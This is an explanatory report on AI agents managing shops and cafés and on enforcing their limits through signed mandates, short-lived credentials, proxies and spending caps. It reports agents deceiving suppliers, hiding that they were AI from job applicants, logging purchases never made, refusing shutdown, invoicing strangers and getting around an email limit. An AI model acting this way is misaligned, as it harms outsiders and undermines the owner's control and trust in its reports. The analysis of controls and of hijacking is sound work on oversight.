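| Bottleneck Labs' test | What to sell, to whom and how | Supplied the accounts, halted two runs, voided the invoices | Bottleneck Labs |

It can be hard to say whether an AI agent or the people running it made a decision, as a dismissal at Andon Market shows. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the store's AI manager, had written an attendance policy in the spring and then lost track of it. According to *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026), Andon eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for any policies and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and Andon's staff reviewed the decision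 and carried it out.

World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*, citing a local newspaper, reports that Andon's engineers had to review the violations repeatedly before they were sure there were grounds for dismissal. Luna recommended the dismissal, but the matter might never have come up without Andon's prompt, and a headline about an AI that fired a worker omits Andon's role.

Human checks probably also made the published losses smaller, because staff caught some of the agents' mistakes before they cost anything. For instance, a customer with an imaginary budget of $1 million asked one of Andon's vending agents to find him new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing them, but a human reviewer stopped it.

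### Whether the agents kept going without requests

The AI agents Luna and Mona have worked for months under standing instructions, with no fresh request for each task. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) reports that Mona runs in cycles of roughly 30 minutes, handling emails and decisions and then going dormant. Project Vend's two agents, a shopkeeper and its manager, were sometimes active even without business to handle, and Anthropic's staff would wake to find that they had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". One message gave the length of the session as 12 hours and 47 minutes.

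But the agents often failed to apply decisions they had made earlier. Every session includes the owner's instruction, but it includes the agent's own policies only if the agent looks them up. So Luna ran the shop for months without applying its own attendance rules. In July, even after the dismissal, it recorded "no issue" when a worker opened the shop 91 minutes late.

An agent's *time horizon* does not show how long it can run a business. This measure, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet that model ran Anthropic's shop for about a month.

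Suppose the model were equally likely to fail in every hour of work. With a time horizon of *h* hours, its chance of getting through *T* hours would be

*P* = 2^(−*T*/*h*).

The shop stayed open, even though an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 1 in 256 chance of getting through an eight-hour day and practically no chance of lasting a month.

The formula fails because METR's tasks have an end and a test of success, so a serious mistake along the way can spoil the result. A shop has no set end or test of success. If the agent sells a cube at a loss, the shop still opens the next day with a little less money. Most of the agent's decisions are also short, even if it keeps making them for months. So how long the agent runs depends on the timer and on whether someone keeps paying.

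A longer time horizon would help with the larger parts of a mandate, such as planning a new shop. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but cautioned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Even a model that could finish a week's work in one go might run an ill-conceived shop for years if its owner didn't mind the losses.

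### Who paid for the mistakes

Andon and Anthropic bore most of the financial losses themselves, as companies running an experiment should. Andon Market's employees have contracts with Andon and guaranteed pay, so they are paid even when the agent loses money. A small business that bought the same software might not be able to guarantee its employees' pay.

The Stockholm agent took up other people's time. It often messaged baristas outside working hours, and when it made a mistake with an order, it often sent the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY". It applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back for revision. The software developer Simon Willison objects that none of these people had agreed to take part, and argues in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) that a human should approve any action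 that affects outsiders.

That is a narrower rule than approving everything. The agent could still plan the menu or move money between budgets on its own, but a person would have to read its emails to suppliers and applications to the police. The amount of reading depends on the business. A café has perhaps a few dozen such messages a day, whereas the Bottleneck agents averaged almost 400 each in three days. A reviewer who stopped the first invoice would have kept the rest from reaching 49 people.

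Bottleneck stopped the Qwen agent's run as soon as its staff saw complaints from recipients, but the agent had already sent all 50 invoices. People who receive a wrong bill complain quickly, but a job applicant who never learned that an AI had interviewed her would not know to complain. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, and explained to an Andon employee that doing so would "likely deter good applicants".

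### Whether incompetence limits these agents

Andon Market and the café have both spent more than they earned, so neither agent could have stayed in business without Andon's money. These losses are somewhat reassuring, because for now an owner who regrets an open-ended mandate can rely on the agent to run out of money, provided she doesn't give it more and it can't borrow.

Lukas Petersson, Andon's co-founder, accepts that simple businesses suit the agents best. A café requires many more decisions than a vending machine because it has staff, deliveries and inspectors. A stress test he ran before a conference supports this view. An agent called Vendo had to buy supplies for the attendees and could not keep up with dozens of simultaneous requests. It recorded purchases it never made, then ordered everything in a rush the night before.

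But incompetence may only be delaying the problem. In less than a year, the office shop went from losing money to mostly profitable weeks. Petersson told Fortune that he doubts humans could do much better at it now, and guessed that agents might run a company like Walmart in about two years. He has an interest in the forecast, and the office shop has advantages that few others have, such as customers who want it to succeed. Scores in simulations have risen too, though simulations leave out practical problems such as managing baristas and keeping display cases full.

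More capable models would stop losing their owners money, but they wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else. The early vending agents harmed their owners by giving goods away. In the simulations, stronger models made money partly by deceiving suppliers and refusing refunds, which harmed customers and rivals. Petersson has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models were more profitable. Profitable models don't have to be ruthless, because developers can train them to behave better, as Opus 4.8 suggests. But an owner who looks only at profit won't notice whether her agent is ruthless.

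Bottleneck's test also weakens the reassurance, since its agents did harm without earning anything. An agent that lacks the skill to win customers can still send invoices to strangers, which takes only an email address and a payment account.

The evidence on whether agents would resist being stopped is thin. Andon's 2025 report found no case in which a vending agent refused maintenance or shutdown. In Fortune's test, Vendo refused when one of the magazine's staff asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. That may have been the right answer, since an owner wouldn't want any customer to be able to close her shop by asking. But it means her own power to stop the agent shouldn't depend on the agent agreeing.

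An owner cannot assume that an agent too weak to do much damage this year will still be weak next year. Luna began running its shop on Sonnet 4.6 and by July was running the same shop on Fable 5. Backlund says Andon will try new models as developers release them. Andon has also opened Pion, its platform for running companies, to outsiders, and their instructions may stay in place through several changes of model. An owner who set her limits to suit the first model would need to review them at each change.

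## Whether scoped and expiring credentials hold an agent to its mandate

An owner can write "never order more than $1,000 of stock" into her agent's instructions, or she can have the ordering system refuse any larger order. A security engineer would call the written instruction a request, because the agent can choose not to follow it, and would call only the refusal a control, because the ordering system applies it whatever the agent decides. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 after tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

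Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that once an agent has powerful tools, instructions alone can't reliably stop an outsider from hijacking it with text hidden in a document. They want the system itself to enforce *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the authority it needs. Systems usually do this with a *credential*, a digital token they check before letting an agent act. A credential can have a scope, which restricts it to certain actions, and an expiry date. Together these could set limits that the instruction "run the shop at a profit" leaves out, though an expiry date limits the mandate only if a person has to renew the credential.

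### A mandate that software can check

The most detailed design is Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, which takes its name from the Italian contract by which one person acts for another. The owner's mandate becomes a record that software can read, with her digital signature over all of it. For a shop's purchasing agent, it might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
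| Principal | The owner, identified by a digital certificate |
| Agent | The purchasing agent, including the version of the model it runs on |
| Permitted actions | Place stock orders, send email |
| Constraints | Coffee, tea and milk only; orders up to $1,000 without asking, and up to $3,000 with her approval; at most 20 emails an hour |
| Conditions | Only from the shop's own server |
| Validity | 1 October to 29 December |
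| Delegation | May pass authority to other agents, but they may not pass it on |

If anyone changes a field, the signature no longer matches and the mandate stops working, so an agent can't raise its own limit by editing the file.

When the agent tries to place an order, a proxy, which is a program between the agent and its tools, checks the signature, the dates and each constraint. It lets a $600 coffee order through. It holds a $1,400 order and shows the owner the order and the clause that requires her approval. It refuses a $4,000 order, along with anything the mandate doesn't mention. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it. No language model takes part in the decision, so the agent can't persuade the proxy to make an exception.

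Checking signatures would have partly solved the problem at the Wall Street Journal, where a reporter's forged board document stripped the manager agent of its powers. The forgery had no valid signature, so a proxy would have kept applying the old limits. But the shop's agent could still have treated the document as genuine. If its mandate let it set any price, it could have cut every price to zero without breaking a rule. To prevent that, the owner would also have needed to include a minimum price in the constraints.

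Racioppi also borrows ratification from the law. An owner can later approve a blocked action, and the system adds her approval to the log without altering the earlier entry. Repeated approvals can widen a human manager's authority, but the proxy will still hold or refuse the next oversized order until the owner signs a wider mandate.

Racioppi describes Mandato as a system under construction and reports targets but no measurements. One target is that, in 95 percent of calls, the check should add no more than 5 percent to the time a tool typically takes. Racioppi also promises to test what share of real customers' rules the system can express. The work so far shows that an engineer can specify such a mandate precisely, but it is still some way from showing that a business can operate with one.

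### One signature and 8,640 credentials

The owner could give her agent a single credential valid for the full 90 days, but a thief who copied it could use it until it expired. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system that separates her long-term authorization from the tokens the agent uses.

The owner signs a *standing delegation*, which records the agent's identity, its widest permitted scope, how often it runs and a fixed end date. The delegation only allows AgentBound to issue short-lived credentials, so it can't itself be used to place an order or send an email. At the start of each cycle, AgentBound checks that the delegation is still valid, fetches the owner's current rules and issues a credential for that cycle's task, with its own expiry and a reference to those rules. If the owner changes a rule, the next credential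 reflects the change, and she doesn't have to authorize the agent again.

Nobody has to approve the next cycle, either. Suppose the standing delegation lasts 90 days, each credential lasts 15 minutes and the agent works around the clock. (Kaul and colleagues propose no particular lifetimes.) AgentBound then issues

4 × 24 × 90 = 8,640

credentials, although the owner signed only once.

Short-lived credentials do make the agent safer. One stolen at a random moment will work for another seven and a half minutes on average, compared with 45 days for a credential that lasts the full term. They also speed up revocation. If the owner cancels the standing delegation at noon, a credential issued at 11:58 expires at 12:13 even if the ordering system is never notified of the cancellation. Racioppi instead deals with this delay by having the proxy refuse every request if its list of cancelled mandates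 is too old.

However, a hijacker who controls the agent doesn't need to steal a credential. If a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to order unwanted stock and the agent follows it, the agent can place the order with a valid credential, and it receives another 15 minutes later.

Short-lived credentials also don't make the agent stop any sooner. If the owner uses it for a time *H*, with credentials that last *c* and a standing delegation that lasts *L*, the software issues *H*/*c* credentials and she signs about *H*/*L* times, so her number of decisions doesn't depend on *c*. Over a year, she signs about four times whether the software automatically renews credentials every 15 minutes (35,040 renewals) or every five minutes (105,120 renewals).

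The end date of the standing delegation protects an owner who loses interest. If she forgets the agent at a random moment, it will run for another 45 days on average, and never more than 90. A 30-day delegation would reduce the average to 15 days, but she would have to sign a new one about 12 times a year.

This works only if the delegation expires unless the owner renews it. If the software renews it by default, the agent can run indefinitely. The agent, like an orchestrator, must also be unable to renew its own authority. An agent that answers the owner's email, for example, could click a renewal link sent to her. Requiring a signature from a key on a device that only she holds would prevent this, though she might still sign without checking what she is approving (discussed below).

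Racioppi's mandate has a further advantage because it names the model as well as the agent. A mandate signed for one model would not cover its replacement, so the owner would have to decide again when the model changed. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, suggests a test in which an auditor changes a model, a prompt or a tool's permissions and measures how quickly the system detects that earlier approvals may no longer apply. If the supplier updates its model every few weeks, a shopkeeper might tire of signing so often, but she would know about each update.

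Kaul and colleagues haven't yet shown how well AgentBound works. They have designed a benchmark to count the forbidden actions that get through with some layers of checking switched off and with all of them on, but they leave the results to a future release.

### Narrowing authority as agents delegate

An agent with a tight mandate could escape it if it could give another agent more authority than it has. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that authority shrink each time one agent gives work to another. For example, an agent with access to all of a company's files might issue a token that can only read one project's folder. The agent that receives the token can add restrictions before passing it on, but can't remove any. In high-stakes work, permission would last only as long as the task. If a monitor detected suspicious behaviour, the system would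 cancel credentials all the way down the chain.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind present these features as examples of what developers could add to existing protocols. They point out that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in way to limit a caller to part of what a tool can do.

Racioppi turns the principle into a rule that a proxy can check. A mandate that one agent gives another is valid only if it permits nothing beyond the first agent's own mandate, keeps every condition in it, expires no later, and never changes "ask first" to "go ahead".

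As with an orchestrator's tasks, every link in a chain can pass this test while the total grows. If the purchasing agent authorizes ten agents to send 20 emails an hour each, together they can send 200. The proxy therefore has to divide one allowance among them, and Racioppi lists the interaction between such quotas and delegation among the design's unsolved problems. (Limits on money need more than a quota, as discussed below.)

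Ibrahim and Li focus on the person at the start of the delegation chain. In their design, an agent can open a folder only if it has an active session in the right part of the organization and a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may open that folder. They give the example of a user called Bob who delegates his access to an agent for one hour, after which the agent's access ends. By the same rule, the agent would lose access if Bob lost his, for instance by leaving the company. If an owner died, closing her account would end her agent's access.

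Ibrahim and Li's design has more support than the others, although of a limited kind. They prove properties of their rules, including that adding agents preserves the permissions people already had, and they measure how long the extra checks take on large artificial sets of permissions. The proofs apply if the recorded permissions are correct. Neither the proofs nor the timings can establish whether an owner who delegates to a shop agent has given it the authority she meant to.

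### Acting, asking and abstaining

If a credential can only allow or forbid an action, the owner must either trust the agent with a $1,400 order or never let it place one. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes a middle option based on a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions the principal has authorized in advance. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and outside it either refers the matter to someone with authority or does nothing.

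In one example, a company's travel agent receives the instruction "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It can then place a hold on a seat and draft a message to the traveller. If the increase is close to the limit, it asks. It may not change an international itinerary without approval.

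Staying within the envelope requires more than permission to use the booking system. An action must fit the request, rest on acceptable evidence, follow an approved method and fall within the agent's authority. An agent could meet the $200 limit and still fail on evidence by using an outdated copy of the travel policy or seat prices more than 15 minutes old, and checking a plain credential would not reveal the mistake.

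Software can't always decide such questions with certainty. Armesto and Kolb therefore also define a probabilistic envelope, which allows an action if it is likely enough to meet all four requirements. More serious actions need a higher probability. The system might require 90 percent for holding a seat and 99 percent for buying one, though these figures are again illustrative.

When the request is in ordinary language, a language model will often have to estimate that chance. The engineers' original control worked regardless of the model's output. Racioppi keeps that property by allowing only rules that a simple program can check, such as a maximum price or a list of approved products. Armesto and Kolb's probabilistic envelope can account for what the owner probably meant, but an error by the model can then let a forbidden action through. A designer can combine the two approaches by letting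 the model narrow an envelope but never widen it. The model could then refer an odd-looking $600 order to the owner, but couldn't approve a $4,000 order.

Armesto and Kolb present a conceptual framework but no new data. They propose an experiment on software changes, travel bookings and customer support to test whether clearer rules reduce unauthorized actions more than giving the model extra time to think.

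### What a scope cannot express

A scoped credential suits the supplier report because the model needs only to read one folder of invoices and write one file. An agent that runs a shop may need access to email, ordering, pricing, advertising and hiring. The more open-ended the goal, the more authority the agent needs, so scoped credentials restrict open-ended mandates least. Racioppi accepts that the worst case is an agent that uses everything its mandate allows. For the purchasing agent, that would include sending 43,200 emails, at 20 an hour for 90 days.

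Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result. Suppose a shop's agent may email other shops and change its own prices. If it asks a rival to agree on a minimum price and then raises its prices to match, it has joined a cartel, as agents did in Andon's simulations. A proxy that checked each action separately would allow both the email and the price change. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a company that lets an employee draft payments and approve them, but never both for the same payment. Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone with a harmful goal can exploit this by splitting the goal into tasks that each look harmless.

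Engineers propose checking sequences of actions as well as single actions. Armesto and Kolb require every step to be permitted and the whole sequence to satisfy rules about order, total risk and who may do what. But someone has to think of those rules, and 20 permitted actions make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, even ignoring order. Most are harmless, so a company would write rules only for the few it already knows to be dangerous, such as drafting and approving a payment. The checks would then miss any dangerous combination the company hadn't anticipated.

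Purpose is even harder to enforce, because an agent that looks up a customer's address to deliver her coffee sends the same request to the same database as one that looks it up to add her to a mailing list she never joined. Racioppi's mandate includes a statement of purpose, but the system only copies it into the log, where an auditor can later compare it with what the agent did. Kaul and colleagues designed AgentBound to address this problem, which they describe as an action that passes every access check but isn't one the owner intended. For example, a refund might be below the agent's limit, but the owner would still want a manager to review it.

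Besides the credential, AgentBound consults rules that the owner has written and signed, and a description from the website or service of what the action will do, including whether it can be undone. AgentBound applies the strictest of the three. If the credential permits an advertising campaign but the owner's rules require review, a person must review the campaign before it can go ahead. This narrows the gap, as long as the owner foresaw the case. Some rules may also depend on how confident the model is, and Kaul and colleagues recognize that an attacker could try to manipulate that figure.

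A designer can sometimes build a tool that works only for its intended purpose. In Bottleneck Labs' test, one agent sent invoices to 50 people who had ordered nothing. A credential that allowed invoicing would have allowed all 50. Racioppi's constraints can include a fixed list of recipients, but a shop gains customers every day, and the owner would have to sign a new mandate for each one. A simpler option is a tool that creates an invoice only from an existing order, which would block such invoices without a rule about fraud, provided the agent can't create the order too. But a designer has to build such a tool for each kind of misuse, and an agent with general access to the web or email has other ways to send a bill.

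Third parties can also give an agent authority that its owner never granted. The same agent got around its email provider's limit by buying a subscription from another provider. A wholesaler might respond to a friendly email from a shop's agent by giving it a login and 30 days' credit. If the shop's owner revokes the agent's mandate, the login still works. Racioppi acknowledges that the design covers only mandates from a single authority, and leaves open how a revocation should spread between organizations. Kaul and colleagues exclude any action that reaches an outside system without passing through AgentBound.

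Engineers can close many of these routes by blocking all of the agent's connections except those through the proxy. The agent then can't use the wholesaler's login unless the owner has permitted that website. But it can still make a commitment in an ordinary email. If it writes "Please send 300 kilograms, we'll pay in November," the wholesaler may ship the coffee, and a simple program can't distinguish the message from any other. The owner could prevent most such surprises by restricting email to approved addresses, or by having a person read every first message to a new supplier, but either measure would make the agent less useful for finding new suppliers.

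### What the extra checks cost

Sending a doubtful case to the owner takes some of her time. Armesto and Kolb write, "Escalating every episode is safe but unusable." They propose measuring the seconds of human attention per authorized action and the share of interruptions that turn out to be justified.

An example shows why that share may be low. Suppose an online retailer's agent takes 400 actions a day, and 2 percent of them, or eight, need the owner's decision. A checker that flags actions for her approval catches 90 percent of those eight and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 392. The owner then receives about 27 requests a day, about seven of them justified. At two minutes each, they take her 54 minutes. The checker also misses an average of 0.8 actions a day that needed her decision, or 72 over the 90-day mandate.

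She could make the checker stricter. If it catches 99 percent of the actions that need her but wrongly flags 15 percent of the rest, it misses only about seven in 90 days. But she then receives 67 requests a day, which take her more than two hours, and only one in eight needs her. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start to approve them by habit. Dykstra adds that an attacker can exploit this by hiding a harmful change among many small ones. If her attention falls far enough, the stricter checker may protect her less than the looser one did.

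Racioppi plans to measure this by recording how long people take to answer and how often they abandon a request. The system sets the waiting action aside so the agent can continue with other work. That helps with routine orders but not when a delay costs money.

In urgent cases, the agent can take a step that is easy to undo and ask for approval before doing the rest. Armesto and Kolb's travel agent holds a seat before anyone decides to buy it. Dykstra suggests that a program defending a computer network might immediately block suspicious traffic for a short time, but need an operator's approval to change the rules permanently. The owner whose agent finds a $5,000 bargain at two in the morning could let it reserve the stock until nine. This removes much of the drawback of human approval, provided the supplier accepts reservations, though it wouldn't help in high-frequency trading.

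The owner also has to spend time writing the rules. Dykstra argues that accountable people must decide in advance which actions an agent may take alone, and that the agent "operates within the policy; it does not author it." A large company can pay specialists to do this. A shopkeeper is more likely to accept the software's default template, and the vendor may have chosen broad permissions so that new customers' agents don't stop every few minutes. Armesto and Kolb caution that too many rules can make a system unusable or merely move the work to reviewers.

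If the owner spends an hour on each review, renewing a 90-day standing delegation takes her about four hours a year, roughly as long as answering 27 requests a day for four and a half days. The review can't stop a bad order placed in the second week, but the agent stops on the ninetieth day unless she renews the delegation.

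## Whether spending caps hold

A bad order in the second week of a 90-day mandate does less damage if the agent can't spend much. The owner can set a *spending cap*, a limit on total spending that the payment or billing system enforces whatever the agent decides. The system declines any payment that would take the agent's total over the limit.

A spending cap is easier to enforce than a rule about purpose, because the system only has to compare the total spent with the limit. But whether the cap holds depends largely on which payments the system counts toward the total, and when it counts them.

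### Per order, per day or in all

A cap can apply to each transaction, to a period such as a day, or to the whole life of the mandate (the figures are illustrative):

| Cap | Example | Most the agent can spend in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | $50 an order | No maximum; $7.3 million at 400 orders a day |
| Per period | $50 a day | $18,250 |
| Life of the mandate | $5,000 in all | $5,000 |

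A cap per transaction protects the owner from one very large mistake, but the agent can get around it by splitting a $200 order into four smaller ones. Daily caps and monthly budgets like Paperclip's limit only the rate of spending. A cap that resets on a fixed date also allows bursts. If the cap is $1,500 a month, the agent can spend $3,000 in two days, half on the last day of one month and half on the first day of the next.

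Only the lifetime cap brings the owner back to make a decision, as an end date does. If she combines the $5,000 lifetime cap with the $1,500 monthly cap, the agent can't reach the lifetime limit before the fourth month. She should keep some money out of the agent's reach, because the shop will still owe wages and deliveries it has already committed to if a cap stops payments midweek.

A limit can also hold while spending continues from another source. In *An Expensive Little Snafu*, the blogger artlu describes an agent program that failed to process a large file and kept retrying in the background. The retries used up each day's allowance of credits in about half an hour, then ran up charges on a pay-as-you-go account for the other 23.5 hours. Artlu noticed after about a week, when the retries had cost a couple of hundred dollars.

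Playtech's *Agenții AI primesc bugete și obiective*, an article for Romanian companies, recommends counting the cost of running an agent separately from its purchases, since the running cost can rise even if the agent buys nothing useful. In Bottleneck Labs' test, a cap on only the agents' bank accounts would have covered about a ninth of the total cost. No spending cap would have stopped one of those agents from invoicing strangers.

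### Gross spending and net loss

Suppose the owner is willing to lose $1,000. With a $1,000 cap on gross spending, the agent has to stop once it has bought $1,000 of stock, even if it has sold that stock for $1,100. With a cap on net loss, the software subtracts revenue from spending, and the agent can carry on until it is $1,000 down. If *L* is the permitted loss and *q* is the revenue the agent earns for each dollar it spends, the most it can spend is

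*S* = *L*/(1 − *q*).

An agent that earns back 90 cents on the dollar can spend $10,000 before it reaches the cap, and one that earns back 99 cents can spend $100,000. An agent that earns back a dollar or more never reaches the cap.

A cap on net loss is the sensible choice for an owner who mainly wants to protect her savings, because a $1,000 cap on gross spending might close a healthy shop in its first week. But a net-loss cap won't keep the business small. If the shop takes in $8,000 a month, she could add a gross spending cap of $7,000 a month. The agent could then restock as usual, but would have to ask her before opening a second shop.

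Net loss is also harder to measure. One of Andon's vending agents agreed to sell store credit far below its value, and a poorly designed system would have recorded the price as revenue. Similarly, if the system values unsold coffee at its purchase price, the agent can buy 300 kilograms that nobody wants without showing any loss. The cap is therefore safer if it counts only cash, and only after customers can no longer reclaim it.

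### Ten workers and the last $5

Even a gross cap can fail if the system records spending too late. Suppose the cap is $100, the agent has spent $95, and ten copies of it are working in parallel. Before any new spending is recorded, each copy checks the budget, finds $5 left and spends $4. Every check was correct at the time, but the copies together spend $40 and bring the total to $135. With a hundred copies, the total would be $495.

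The remedy, as with an orchestrator's tasks, is to reserve the money before each action. The software works out

available = cap − spent − reserved,

and sets the money aside in the same step, so that no other request can come in between. The first copy finds $5 available and reserves $4. The second finds $1, and the software refuses it and the other eight. If the first copy's bill comes to only $3.20, the software records that sum as spent and releases the other 80 cents. The total can't exceed $100, however many copies are running.

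To reserve enough money, the software needs the highest possible price in advance. A bag of coffee has a set price, but a model's reply costs more the longer it is, so the software has to reserve enough for the longest reply it allows. If that reply could cost $4 but a typical one costs 50 cents, then when $5 is left, only one agent can request a reply at a time, even though $5 would pay for ten typical replies. A designer who wants the agents to work faster therefore has a reason to let them proceed and add up the bills afterwards.

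If a message is lost and the supplier's system doesn't respond, the agent may treat the order as failed and place it again. Playtech recommends that the software recognize a repeated request and check what happened to the first. It should keep the money reserved until the outcome is confirmed.

In *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, Bartak (2026), of the software company Orbyt Labs, reports that a one-cent ceiling stopped work only after estimated usage had reached about 48 cents in one case and 40 cents in another. The system was supposed to reserve the money beforehand, but it measured the cost after the work and then stopped. The test was small, and a one-cent ceiling makes the overshoot look dramatic. An extra 47 cents on a $100 cap would hardly matter, but the excess grows with the number of agents running and with the delay before the system counts their costs.

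That delay can apparently last for days. In *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a user of Google's developer forum reports owing €138 despite a cap of €8. The user guesses that a research agent kept running for more than 92 hours after reporting an error. Nobody has verified the account.

### When the balance refills itself

A prepaid balance works as a lifetime cap because the agent has to stop when the money is gone, but automatic top-up removes that limit. In August 2026, Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, found that a weekend of programming with an AI agent had cost him $1,000. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jenkins had set the account paying for the sessions to refill by $1,000 whenever it ran out, and that it had charged his card without prompting him.

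Jenkins had removed the limit that an empty account would have imposed, so the agent had no limit to break through. He had no company limit either, although many of his employees do and have to ask for approval when they reach it. He was also working with the agent from his phone, so he could have noticed the cost earlier. Afterwards he sent simple tasks to cheaper models and made the AI give shorter answers. These steps reduce the cost of each task, but an agent that keeps working can still empty the account, which will then refill.

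In another case, the journalist Reed Albergotti left OpenAI's Codex working unattended on a computer at home while he spent two weeks in Europe with a poor data connection. The agent went into a loop, reviewing the same data again and again. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI makes mistakes, too* that OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, until the bill was just under $500. He had never set a limit on these top-ups, and each was small enough to ignore. OpenAI gave him no refund.

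Some services offer a monthly limit on automatic top-ups but leave it off by default. Taskade, which sells AI software, lists "No limit" as the default on its help page and lets customers choose $200, $500 or $1,000 instead. A limit may also cover only one of a customer's automatic top-ups. In an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, *Enabling auto-reload on an API key has silently enabled uncapped auto-reload*, a user describes setting a monthly maximum of $30 and being charged $192.24 in two days. The user says they then found a second automatic top-up, with no maximum, switched on in a different part of the account.

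Even when the money does run out, the principal can reverse the stop within hours by adding more. At the media company Every, a heavy test of a new model emptied the firm's credits overnight, and its card was declined despite automatic reloading. Every's *Our AI Costs Jumped 230 Percent. I’m Not Setting Token Budgets—Yet* reports that staff had added funds to the card by 10 a.m. They at least knew the money was gone when they decided to add more, a decision Jenkins and Albergotti never had to make.

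### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Payment companies are also building limits into purchases. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. According to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 added support for purchases that an agent makes while its user is absent.

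Suppose the owner wants coffee for at most $200, from either of two suppliers, by the end of October. Her agent drafts an *open mandate* containing these conditions. She approves it on a screen that no language model controls, perhaps with a fingerprint, and can then leave. The signed mandate names the agent's own digital key, so another program can't use it.

When the agent finds suitable coffee for $180, the merchant signs a description of the order and the agent signs a *closed mandate* for that exact purchase. The agent sends both mandates to the company that holds the owner's payment details, which compares the purchase with her conditions and issues a token to pay for it. The merchant separately checks that the goods are the ones she allowed. If the merchant isn't sure the order matches what she wanted, it can require her to return and approve it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*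 requires ordinary code to do all this checking, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else, because it treats the agent as a potential attacker.

The payment token can come from a card network. The firm that processes the payment must confirm that the token covers this particular order, and putting the closed mandate inside the token is one way to make that possible. The token then carries one merchant, one amount and any expiry time in the mandate. A hijacked agent couldn't use it to pay someone else or to pay the same merchant more. Mastercard has contributed a related system, Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance, according to the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol*.

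AP2 can also authorize repeated payments. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows one payment a month, at most 12 times, and another sets a total budget of $1,000. Every approved payment counts towards the budget and revenue never offsets spending, so the budget is a lifetime cap on gross spending. This is the type of cap that an instruction like "run the shop at a profit" most needs, but the owner has to ask for it. The documentation recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task but doesn't require an expiry, and a repeating mandate needs no maximum number of payments.

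Simultaneous payments could also exceed the budget. The checking company adds a payment to the running total only after approving it, so two requests that arrive together could both pass against the old total, as the ten workers' requests did. AP2 forbids overlapping use of a mandate, but that rule applies to the shopping agent, the participant AP2's designers trust least. The checking company would also have to reserve each payment's amount when it checks the budget.

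Other details suit single purchases better than a standing instruction. The list of permitted goods covers only one order, because the designers haven't decided how to prevent duplicates. The documentation could also cause mistakes over units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in cents but uses 100.50 as an example, and it gives no unit for its budget example of 1000.00. Software that confused dollars with cents would set a cap a hundred times too high or too low.

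AP2's checks restrict the agent, but they leave the owner free to sign another mandate whenever the first runs out.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets have had automated buyers for much longer. On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million because a program failed to detect that it had finished its work. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the failure.

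Knight's program took a customer's order for a certain number of shares and split it into smaller orders, which it sent to the market. An old function, unused since 2003, had relied on a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and never retested the function. In July 2012 a technician copied new software to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, where orders meant for the new software activated the old function. Without a working counter, that server could not stop when a customer's order had been filled.

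In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it had bought by mistake, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Many of these trades went into an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Senior staff saw the positions building up as the market opened, but their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Some trading groups had limits of their own, but these didn't count outstanding orders, so several orders could be approved against the same remaining allowance.

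Gwern attributes Knight's losses to how few people firms keep in a fast process. The SEC's findings only partly support this. Staff had a chance to prevent the losses before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, more people at the screens could have done little at $2.5 million a second, whereas an automatic block on new orders could have stopped the losses almost at once.

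### Limits the customer can't raise

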